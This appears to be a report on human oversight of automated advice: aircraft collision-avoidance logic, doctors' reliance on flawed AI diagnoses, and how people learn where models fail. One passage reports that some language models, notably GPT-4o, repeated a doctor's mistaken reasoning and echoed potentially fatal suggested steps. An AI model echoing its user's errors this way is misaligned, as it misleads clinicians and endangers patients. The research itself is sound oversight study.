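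The first example makes sense once the penalties are added up. Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1, and each advisory or reversal a penalty of 0.01. If an immediate advisory has a 30% chance of pointing the wrong way and needing a reversal, its expected penalty is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.013. Now suppose the system waits a few seconds, with a 40% chance that the aircraft drift apart and need no advisory, and otherwise issues one in the right direction. The expected penalty is then 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. Waiting is better unless it raises the chance of a near collision by more than 0.7 percentage points. But a pilot who sees an aircraft approaching at the same height and hears nothing is likely to conclude that the system has failed.

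### Making the advice acceptable

An order can't prevent a collision if pilots refuse to follow it, so the designers also adjusted the advice to suit pilots. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, describe nine rounds of changes over fifteen months. The first version was much safer than TCAS in simulations, but it reversed its orders nearly five times as often. In one encounter, its advice changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still did not prevent the near collision. It also told pilots to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54% more often than TCAS did.

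The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite, which ruled it out. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the order and what the aircraft was already doing. By the ninth version, ACAS X reversed its orders about two-thirds less often than TCAS, issued 53% fewer crossing orders, and had a 59% lower risk of a near collision. A small drawback was that the system now started with gentler orders and had to strengthen them 6% more often than TCAS.

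Designers can also include the pilot's unreliability in the calculation. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer compared logic designed for pilots who always respond after exactly five seconds with logic designed for pilots who have a one-in-six chance of responding each second. The second kind also takes five seconds on average, but some respond at once and others much later, and they often ignore a change of order. The researchers tested both designs and TCAS on half a million simulated encounters:

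| Near collisions per 100,000 encounters | Pilots respond predictably | Pilots respond unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 |
| New logic, designed for predictable pilots | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| New logic, designed for unpredictable pilots | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Designing for unpredictable pilots had almost no downside when pilots behaved well and halved the number of near collisions when they did not. It made advisories slightly more frequent, in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%, though TCAS issued them in 47.5%. The new logic also estimates from the aircraft's movement whether the pilot is obeying, and uses that estimate to choose its next order. TCAS needed a special rule for this after the Überlingen collision.

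### The European test

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares TCAS with ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft. The simulations covered close encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. The safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater with ACAS Xa when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% greater when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer advisories.

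These results suggest that a better warning system can partly make up for pilots' failure to respond. Fewer needless advisories might also make pilots more willing to obey the rest, but the study could not test this because its simulated pilots either followed a standard response or did nothing.

EUROCONTROL looked deliberately for cases where the new system did worse, and found several:

| | ACAS Xa | TCAS |
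|---|---|---|
| Very close encounters that led to an advisory | 85% | 97% |
| Encounters with an unequipped aircraft in which pilots got less than five seconds' warning before an advisory | 104 | 71 |
| Advisories to aircraft climbing or descending slowly while one aircraft levelled off 1,000 feet from the other | 6 | 1 |

TCAS was also slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, and ACAS Xa more often took aircraft over 300 feet from their planned height. The very close encounters without an advisory involved aircraft approaching each other very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety. EUROCONTROL still recommended telling pilots in training that ACAS Xa will sometimes give no advisory when another aircraft is very close, so pilots have to learn to accept this as well as follow the advisories they do receive.

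Katz and colleagues report that, as well as running simulations, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters and then tested the system for nine months in ordinary operations across the United States, which revealed further faults in the alerts and the tracking of other aircraft. In *NPA 2023-04* (2023), the European aviation regulator EASA proposed allowing the new system in European airspace.

### Deferring is different from checking

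Some advisories are wrong, and a pilot who obeys every advisory will not catch them. In the American simulations by Holland and colleagues, TCAS failed to prevent about 19 of every 1,000 near collisions that would have happened without it, and caused about 16 new ones. ACAS X failed to prevent about 7 and caused about 8. Obeying is still the better policy, because both systems prevent far more near collisions than they cause, and a pilot has only seconds to tell a harmful order from a good one that looks odd.

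The case for deference depends on the task being narrow. The system uses little more than the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and it chooses from a short list of orders. Everyone agrees on what counts as failure, and engineers can simulate billions of hours of the task. Obeying the system offers no protection outside that task. When a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, TCAS worked as designed, according to Katz and colleagues, who see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters. Similar deference to automated checks on AI agents might be justified for a task this narrow, but an agent that can write any program or send any message is much harder to test this way.

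Engineers and regulators, rather than pilots, do most of the work of looking for errors in the advisories. Each advisory is broadcast automatically, so they can compare thousands of cases and look for patterns that no single crew could notice. This is slow, and EUROCONTROL mentions two recent faults in TCAS equipment that took more than twelve months to detect and correct. Learning to obey advisories does not make pilots better at recognising a faulty one. The captain of the mail flight to Tromsø made a similar mistake by following a broken attitude display into a dive.

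## Doctors who are shown wrong AI advice

A doctor who gets advice from an AI system has to judge it, and can go wrong by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. To measure both errors, researchers give doctors advice that the researchers know is right in some cases and wrong in others.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone and then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctors could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

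The doctors did less well when they and CORA disagreed. They kept a correct initial answer only 65% of the time when CORA was wrong, and switched 64% of the time when CORA was right and they were wrong. Their answers still improved considerably on balance, mainly because CORA was right in 171 of these disagreements and the doctor in only 48.

Some people resist wrong AI advice because they resist advice in general. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that misleading AI advice lowered accuracy on a professional dermatology task from 51.0% to 43.9%, a smaller drop than the 17 points for non-experts on an art task. The dermatology participants kept their own correct answers about 85% of the time, but they accepted correct advice only about 10% of the time when their own answer was wrong. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies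 of second-opinion systems in which ignoring good advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice.

### How much experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an older experiment, compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

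| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by 37 percentage points among the very experienced radiologists and by 60 among the inexperienced ones, so the drop was somewhat more than a third smaller for the experienced group. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

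*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the experiment used no real AI system. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so the drop combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from right ones.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

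The study had too few readers to establish that experts are immune to wrong AI advice. The task may also explain why they did better than the mammography experts. The AI marked a particular spot, which an expert could examine and recognise as a harmless branching of the artery. A BI-RADS rating is a judgement about the whole image, and there is less to check it against.

Doctors seem to learn less from working with an AI system than from the medical work itself. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that doctors struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Its experiments were simple, and doctors could only choose whether or not to give a treatment. They did not know whether anyone had validated the system, and may have assumed that someone had.

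### A 20-hour course in AI

Hospitals could also teach doctors about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

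Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points.

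The trial shows that doctors who have taken such a course remain vulnerable to wrong AI advice. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial doesn't measure whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done worse. No group worked without AI, so some of the gap may again come from losing correct advice rather than from being misled. The cases were fictitious, and the affected group received wrong advice on half of them, probably far more often than a doctor would in ordinary use.

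Later work has not measured how much training helps doctors who are shown wrong AI advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 doctors, all trained to use LLMs. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students, who heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then practised with a chatbot. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to train only half of the doctors and then show all of them flawed advice. A general course may also help less than practice at finding planted errors.

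### Explanations and citations

An explanation should let the doctor check the AI's reasoning instead of guessing whether its conclusion is right. Citations should do the same by pointing to the evidence.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, citations did carry useful information. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question thought that at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. The doctors gave more weight to answers that seemed well supported, as they should, but they did so for wrong answers too:

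| Disagreement | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. The doctors themselves judged whether the sources gave support, so the comparison is not randomised, and someone who already doubted their own answer may have judged more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show whether citations did more good than harm overall.

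*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied what people saw. The AI's advice was right in 75% of cases. Participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice 61.8% of the time with plain advice, 63.9% with explanations, and 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of data. But participants with the richer displays were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They scored higher because they followed the AI more often, and someone who always followed it would have scored 75%.

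The explanations changed how readily people accepted the AI's advice, but not how well they could tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Research with clinicians is not much more encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which a biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy and explanations did not fully offset the harm. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions two in which clinicians' reliance on AI did not change despite explanations or better integration into their work.

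Explanations also take time to check. A doctor has to read a cited source to find out whether it supports the answer, and a quick look that only confirms the source exists may be worse than not looking at all.

### Displayed confidence

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing doctors the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Doctors could then concentrate on cases where the system has low confidence. This works only if the displayed confidence is low when the system is likely to be wrong.

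*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 doctors with AI training on six cases. They had optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other doctors', with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

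That is roughly half the drop in doctors' performance after flawed advice in the 2025 trial, although the trials used different models and different doctors. It is the best result among these remedies for doctors facing advice that is often wrong. The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped.

The rating was an average from three language models of different families, not ChatGPT's own confidence, so the traffic light was a second checker. It has the same weakness as a second operator in a control room, because models that share ChatGPT's mistake will give it a green light. A doctor can read the light at a glance, but a hospital would have to run three more models on every case.

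Doctors' own confidence is a poor guide to whether an AI's advice is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident when they had the AI, but their confidence did not depend on whether its advice was right.

### Committing to a judgement first

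People who see an answer before they have thought about the question tend to stay close to that answer, which psychologists call anchoring. If doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's advice, they should have something to compare the advice with.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested the order in which the doctor and the AI analysed a case, using 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. After both had analysed the case, the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

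| | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 10 min 31 s | 11 min 28 s |
| Doctors who would use it in their daily job | 96% | 95% |
| Sampled cases in which the AI listed all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses | 3% | 48% |

Doctors without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. Doctors gained no advantage from giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, they scored 8.9 points lower than doctors who saw the AI's answer first. Six of the 43 doctors in the doctor-first group failed to follow the procedure in every case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answer. Excluding those six, answering first took about a minute and a half longer per case.

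The researchers planted no errors in the trial, and the AI was better than the doctors on average, so the trial did not test how well doctors resist wrong advice. Anchoring on an adviser that is usually right does little harm. The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues did face wrong advice, and they had all committed to an answer first. They still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether they would have given up more if they hadn't committed first.

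In the doctor-first version (the last row of the table), the AI saw the doctor's diagnoses before giving its own and often repeated them. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases, giving them a doctor's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. The share of answers that included the correct diagnosis fell by 5.4 percentage points on average. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but did not fall for the strongest setting of Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal.

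A doctor who tells the AI their diagnosis and gets the same one back may take it as independent confirmation. The obvious solution is to record the doctor's judgement but withhold it from the model until the model has given its own. Lopez and colleagues also found that models recovered the lost accuracy when the prompt stated that the doctor was uncertain.

A milder way to make doctors think for themselves is to offer them several options instead of one answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tried this with 228 critical-care doctors, who chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The cases were difficult, and the AI's advice on them was often poor. A panel of five experts had already rated the possible treatments.

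| What the doctor saw | Chose the best treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation did best, which is the opposite of what the idea predicts. Its lead was statistically significant over the list of options to avoid, but not over no advice. Doctors who received a poor recommendation often chose a similar treatment instead, such as a slightly different dose, and many of these choices were better than the recommendation. Several wrote that the AI had made them reconsider the patient. The lists were less popular. One doctor called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 said they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

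### What happens to skill after routine use

All of these remedies rely on doctors who could do the job without AI, and routine use may weaken that ability. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced the system to 22.4% afterwards.

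The main objection is that the study was observational. It compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between them. It had no comparison group of similar doctors who had never used AI, and it did not show whether the loss would grow, level off or disappear with practice. The result is only moderate evidence for Bainbridge's prediction that monitoring erodes skill.

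*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by contrast, suggests that clinicians can learn from AI advice. Its system, AI Consult, checked clinicians' decisions during a visit and showed a red alert when it found a serious problem. Over time, fewer visits started with a red alert, apparently because clinicians were avoiding common mistakes before the AI had commented. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end, and may have stopped paying attention.

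The difference may depend on whether the doctor or the AI acts first. The colonoscopy system points to the growth while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor gets less practice at searching. AI Consult responds after the clinician has acted, more like a teacher giving feedback. No study has compared the two on the same task, but if this explanation is right, having doctors make their own judgement first could protect their skill even when it does not improve the decision at hand.

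### When doctor and AI together beat both

A person and an AI system working together usually do better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, in medicine and many other fields. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people without it. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two.

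The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, when the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

The newer analysis makes the first half of this less certain. Where the person was stronger than the AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found no large advantage for the pair over the person alone. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, and people gained more when the AI gave explanations. But these two findings come from comparing experiments that may differ in other ways, so they do not show that dividing the work or adding explanations causes the improvement.

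On some medical tasks, a doctor and an AI together do better than either alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care. They gave high marks to 85% of the AI drafts that a doctor had revised, compared with 65% of the explanations by doctors alone and 53% of those by AI alone. In this task the doctor has time to edit a text instead of accepting or rejecting a verdict. The sepsis experiment also fits this pattern, since doctors had more knowledge of hard cases than the AI and used its suggestion as a starting point.

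Another approach is to combine the doctor's and the AI's judgments with a formula. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* averaged the AI's probability with a senior clinician's stated confidence. The combined result was 98.1% accurate, compared with 96.8% for the senior clinicians and about 97% for the AI. The gain is small, but the clinician never sees the AI's answer and so cannot be swayed by it.

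Reading scans for cancer may be another exception. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies, in which clinicians caught 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it. They also correctly cleared 87% of healthy scans with AI and 82% without it. That would raise d′, a measure of how well they told the two kinds of scan apart, from about 1.3 to 1.9, though the overall difference was not statistically significant. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

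Outside radiology, some doctors now doubt that supervision improves accuracy. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises an article in the medical journal JAMA by Emanuel and colleagues, who expect AI alone to outperform doctors who use it on five kinds of thinking task. They cite a study in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% and doctors using it scored 76%. Most of their evidence comes from written or simulated cases, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

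Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found a similar result with a newer model but drew a more hopeful conclusion. In their randomised study, 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for real referral cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI, but worse than many AI systems alone. The doctors often left out good recommendations from the AI. If they had included them, the combined plans would have been better than both the doctors and the AI as the doctors had used it.

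Average scores also don't show how often the advice could seriously harm a patient. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. To notice a missing test, a doctor has to think about what the patient needs independently of the AI's list, because nothing on the list will look wrong.

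## Learning to predict what an AI model will get wrong

An AI would save doctors little time if they checked every recommendation as thoroughly as if they were working through the case alone. Other overseers have the same problem, so they check most carefully the outputs they think are likely to be wrong. To do this well, they have to predict where the system fails.

### Judging a model as if it were a person

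People often expect an AI's abilities to follow the usual human pattern. If it succeeds at a hard task, they expect it to manage easier ones, and if it fails at an easy task, they expect it to fail at harder ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this habit "human projection" in *Human Learning about AI*.

Researchers gave 414 school maths problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to a sample of people. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%, but ChatGPT's results had no relation to how hard people found each problem. Another 911 people then predicted ChatGPT's answers. They expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was half as strong as when a separate group predicted a person's answers. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

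In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI. Humans did better on the easy set (78% against 66%) and the AI did far better on the hard set (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give easy problems to the human and hard ones to the AI. After 60 choices, with feedback on each, 34% of the people who had used a human-like AI with a name still chose it for everything. When the researchers presented the AI as a neutral "black box", only 15% did, and 73% split the work correctly, compared with 55% for the human-like AI. This is a large gain for such a simple change, although it comes from a single maths task.

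Projection can also discourage people from using a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot that is usually accurate. Some parents saw mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others saw answers that were just as useless but less related to the question. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the human-like mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the less related answers.

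*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that people can often tell when a program will misclassify an image, for instance because the light is poor, but that some errors still surprise them. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) studied choices rather than errors and found that people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's.

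### How much people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate.

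For most random pairs of questions, seeing an AI model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of whether it would get the other right. For example, they inferred nothing about a model's arithmetic from its correct answer about a sitcom. When people did revise their estimates, they did so consistently enough for a small language model to learn the pattern. The small model predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

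These inferences often failed. Llama-2, a language model from Meta, calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of the players' positions in one football puzzle but not in an almost identical one.

A more capable model can therefore cause more mistakes. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user gives the first model only arithmetic but trusts the second with all of mathematics. With ten questions of each type, the first model gets all 10 of its questions right. The second gets 20 out of 30 right, so a third of the answers the user relies on are wrong, even though the second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

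To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight language models. The score goes up when people expect a right answer and get one, or doubt an answer that turns out to be wrong. The more certainty a user needs before relying on the model, the more the wrong answers count:

| Model | User needs 50% certainty | 90% | 99% |
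|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes carried a small penalty and worst when they carried the largest. The differences in the last column are small, however. That column depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, and its scores imply that people would give any of these models a roughly 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. The expectations in this test came from the program that had learned to imitate the participants, who had judged an unnamed model.

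All eight models are now old, but Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that leading models are still jagged, failing some tasks that most people find simple. Knowing a model's strong subjects only partly solves this problem. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) finds that performance varied widely even between tasks built from the same dataset, and recommends testing a model on each task separately.

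### Slow learning and carried-over trust

People also learn slowly from seeing how an AI performs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks but stayed fixed within each one. People adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an earlier belief with new evidence.

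Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and is as sure of this as if they had seen it get eight of ten answers right. The AI then gets only four of the next ten right. By Bayes' rule, they should now expect it to be right 60% of the time, which is 12 out of 20 when both sets of ten are counted. Someone who lowers their estimate by only half as much would still expect 70%.

Beliefs about the AI also carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, before seeing any results. Some carry-over is reasonable, since a model that is good at one thing is often good at others. But an overseer who has watched an agent write clean code for a week may trust it too much when it first handles a payment.

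Surprising errors don't always make people use an AI tool less, though. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on a new diagram, with a prize of 50 cents if it succeeded.

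Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. A calculator, for instance, is superhuman at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation, yet people know when to use one. The researchers also showed the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easier to spot than it would be in ordinary work.

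The bids are another sign of slow learning. If the tool had worked as well for the participants as in the demonstration, an increase in errors from 10% to 50% would have made it worth 20 cents less, but bids fell by only 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have had other reasons to doubt that they would win.

### Simple, complex and random errors

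Whether people can learn where an AI fails depends on the kind of errors it makes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how well people learn an AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. In their game, set on a factory line, an AI called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. Players could accept the label or press a button to get the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. The right labels were random, so players could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

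One player faced a version of Marvin that failed on all small circles. The player first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then mistakenly trusted it on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour made no difference.

A boundary is simple if a short description, such as "red squares", covers all the errors. Players scored lower when the errors fell into two unrelated groups, such as red squares and small circles. They also scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because each mistake had more possible explanations.

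The researchers then made the errors partly random. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects in the bad group and was always right about objects outside it. Players still improved with practice, though more randomness made it harder to learn when to trust him. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the bad group and 15% of all other objects, and the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

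The payoffs help explain this. Outside the bad group, accepting a label had always earned 4 cents. With 15% errors, it earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). Accepting was still the best choice, but the average gain was so small that a few unlucky losses could hide it.

Each version had 25 players. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying, so ordinary users may learn less well. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has yet compared different patterns of AI errors. A language model is probably closer to the hardest version of the game than to the easiest, because its inputs have countless features and it may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next.

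### When a better model makes the pair worse

When a developer updates a model, much of what an overseer has learned about where it fails can become outdated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is more accurate overall but makes errors on elderly patients.

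Suppose there are 1,000 patients, of whom 400 are elderly. The doctor accepts the AI's predictions for the elderly patients. She checks the predictions for the other 600 and corrects 80% of the errors:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 95% | 98% |
| Errors on elderly patients | 0 | 20 |
| Errors on younger patients | 50 | 0 |
| Errors the doctor corrects | 40 | 0 |
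| Errors that remain | 10 | 20 |

The AI makes 30 fewer errors, but the doctor misses twice as many as before. She also spends time checking 600 predictions that are now all correct.

Bansal and colleagues found the same effect in the factory game. Players labelled 150 objects, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of on all blue squares, and their results improved. For others the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. They did worse than a group who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn again which objects Marvin got wrong.

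The researchers measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model gets right too. They trained simple prediction models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on repeat offending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The extra data made every model more accurate, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%.

A high compatibility score doesn't guarantee safety either. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the new model is right in 930 of the 950 cases the old one got right, so its compatibility is 98%. The harm is still serious because the 20 new errors are all in cases the doctor has stopped checking. A developer who wants to prevent this has to know in which cases users trust the model, as well as how many cases have changed.

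Developers can make updates more compatible by changing what a program is penalised for during training:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on cases the old model got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more. None of these experiments involved updating a large language model, and companies now replace those every few months.

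An update can also improve a model in ways users never notice. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes an "abstention trap" in which people give a model only the tasks they already consider safe, and so never find out that it has become good at others. After an update, an overseer would therefore need to retest the model both on tasks it used to do reliably and on tasks it used to fail.

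### Teaching people where a model fails

A company can teach users about a model's weaknesses before they start using it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents an automatic way to do this. The researchers first recorded how people performed a task alone and when they chose to rely on the AI. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group in plain words, and new users studied these descriptions before they started work.

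The researchers tried this on two tasks. The training raised accuracy by 5.2%, compared with no training, when people had to spot traffic lights in unclear pictures taken from a car. It had no effect when they answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Some users in the second task got no training and instead saw a recommendation with each question on whether to use the AI. They did worse than users with no help.

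The difference may arise because people can see what makes a picture unclear but cannot easily see what makes a question hard for a language model. If a model's success varies widely within one subject, a rule such as "do not rely on it for law" will be wrong much of the time. The study did not test this explanation.

Users also have trouble stating the lesson themselves. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, participants saw examples and had to describe where the AI was weak. Only half did so correctly. They went on to perform significantly better, though they may simply have been more careful.

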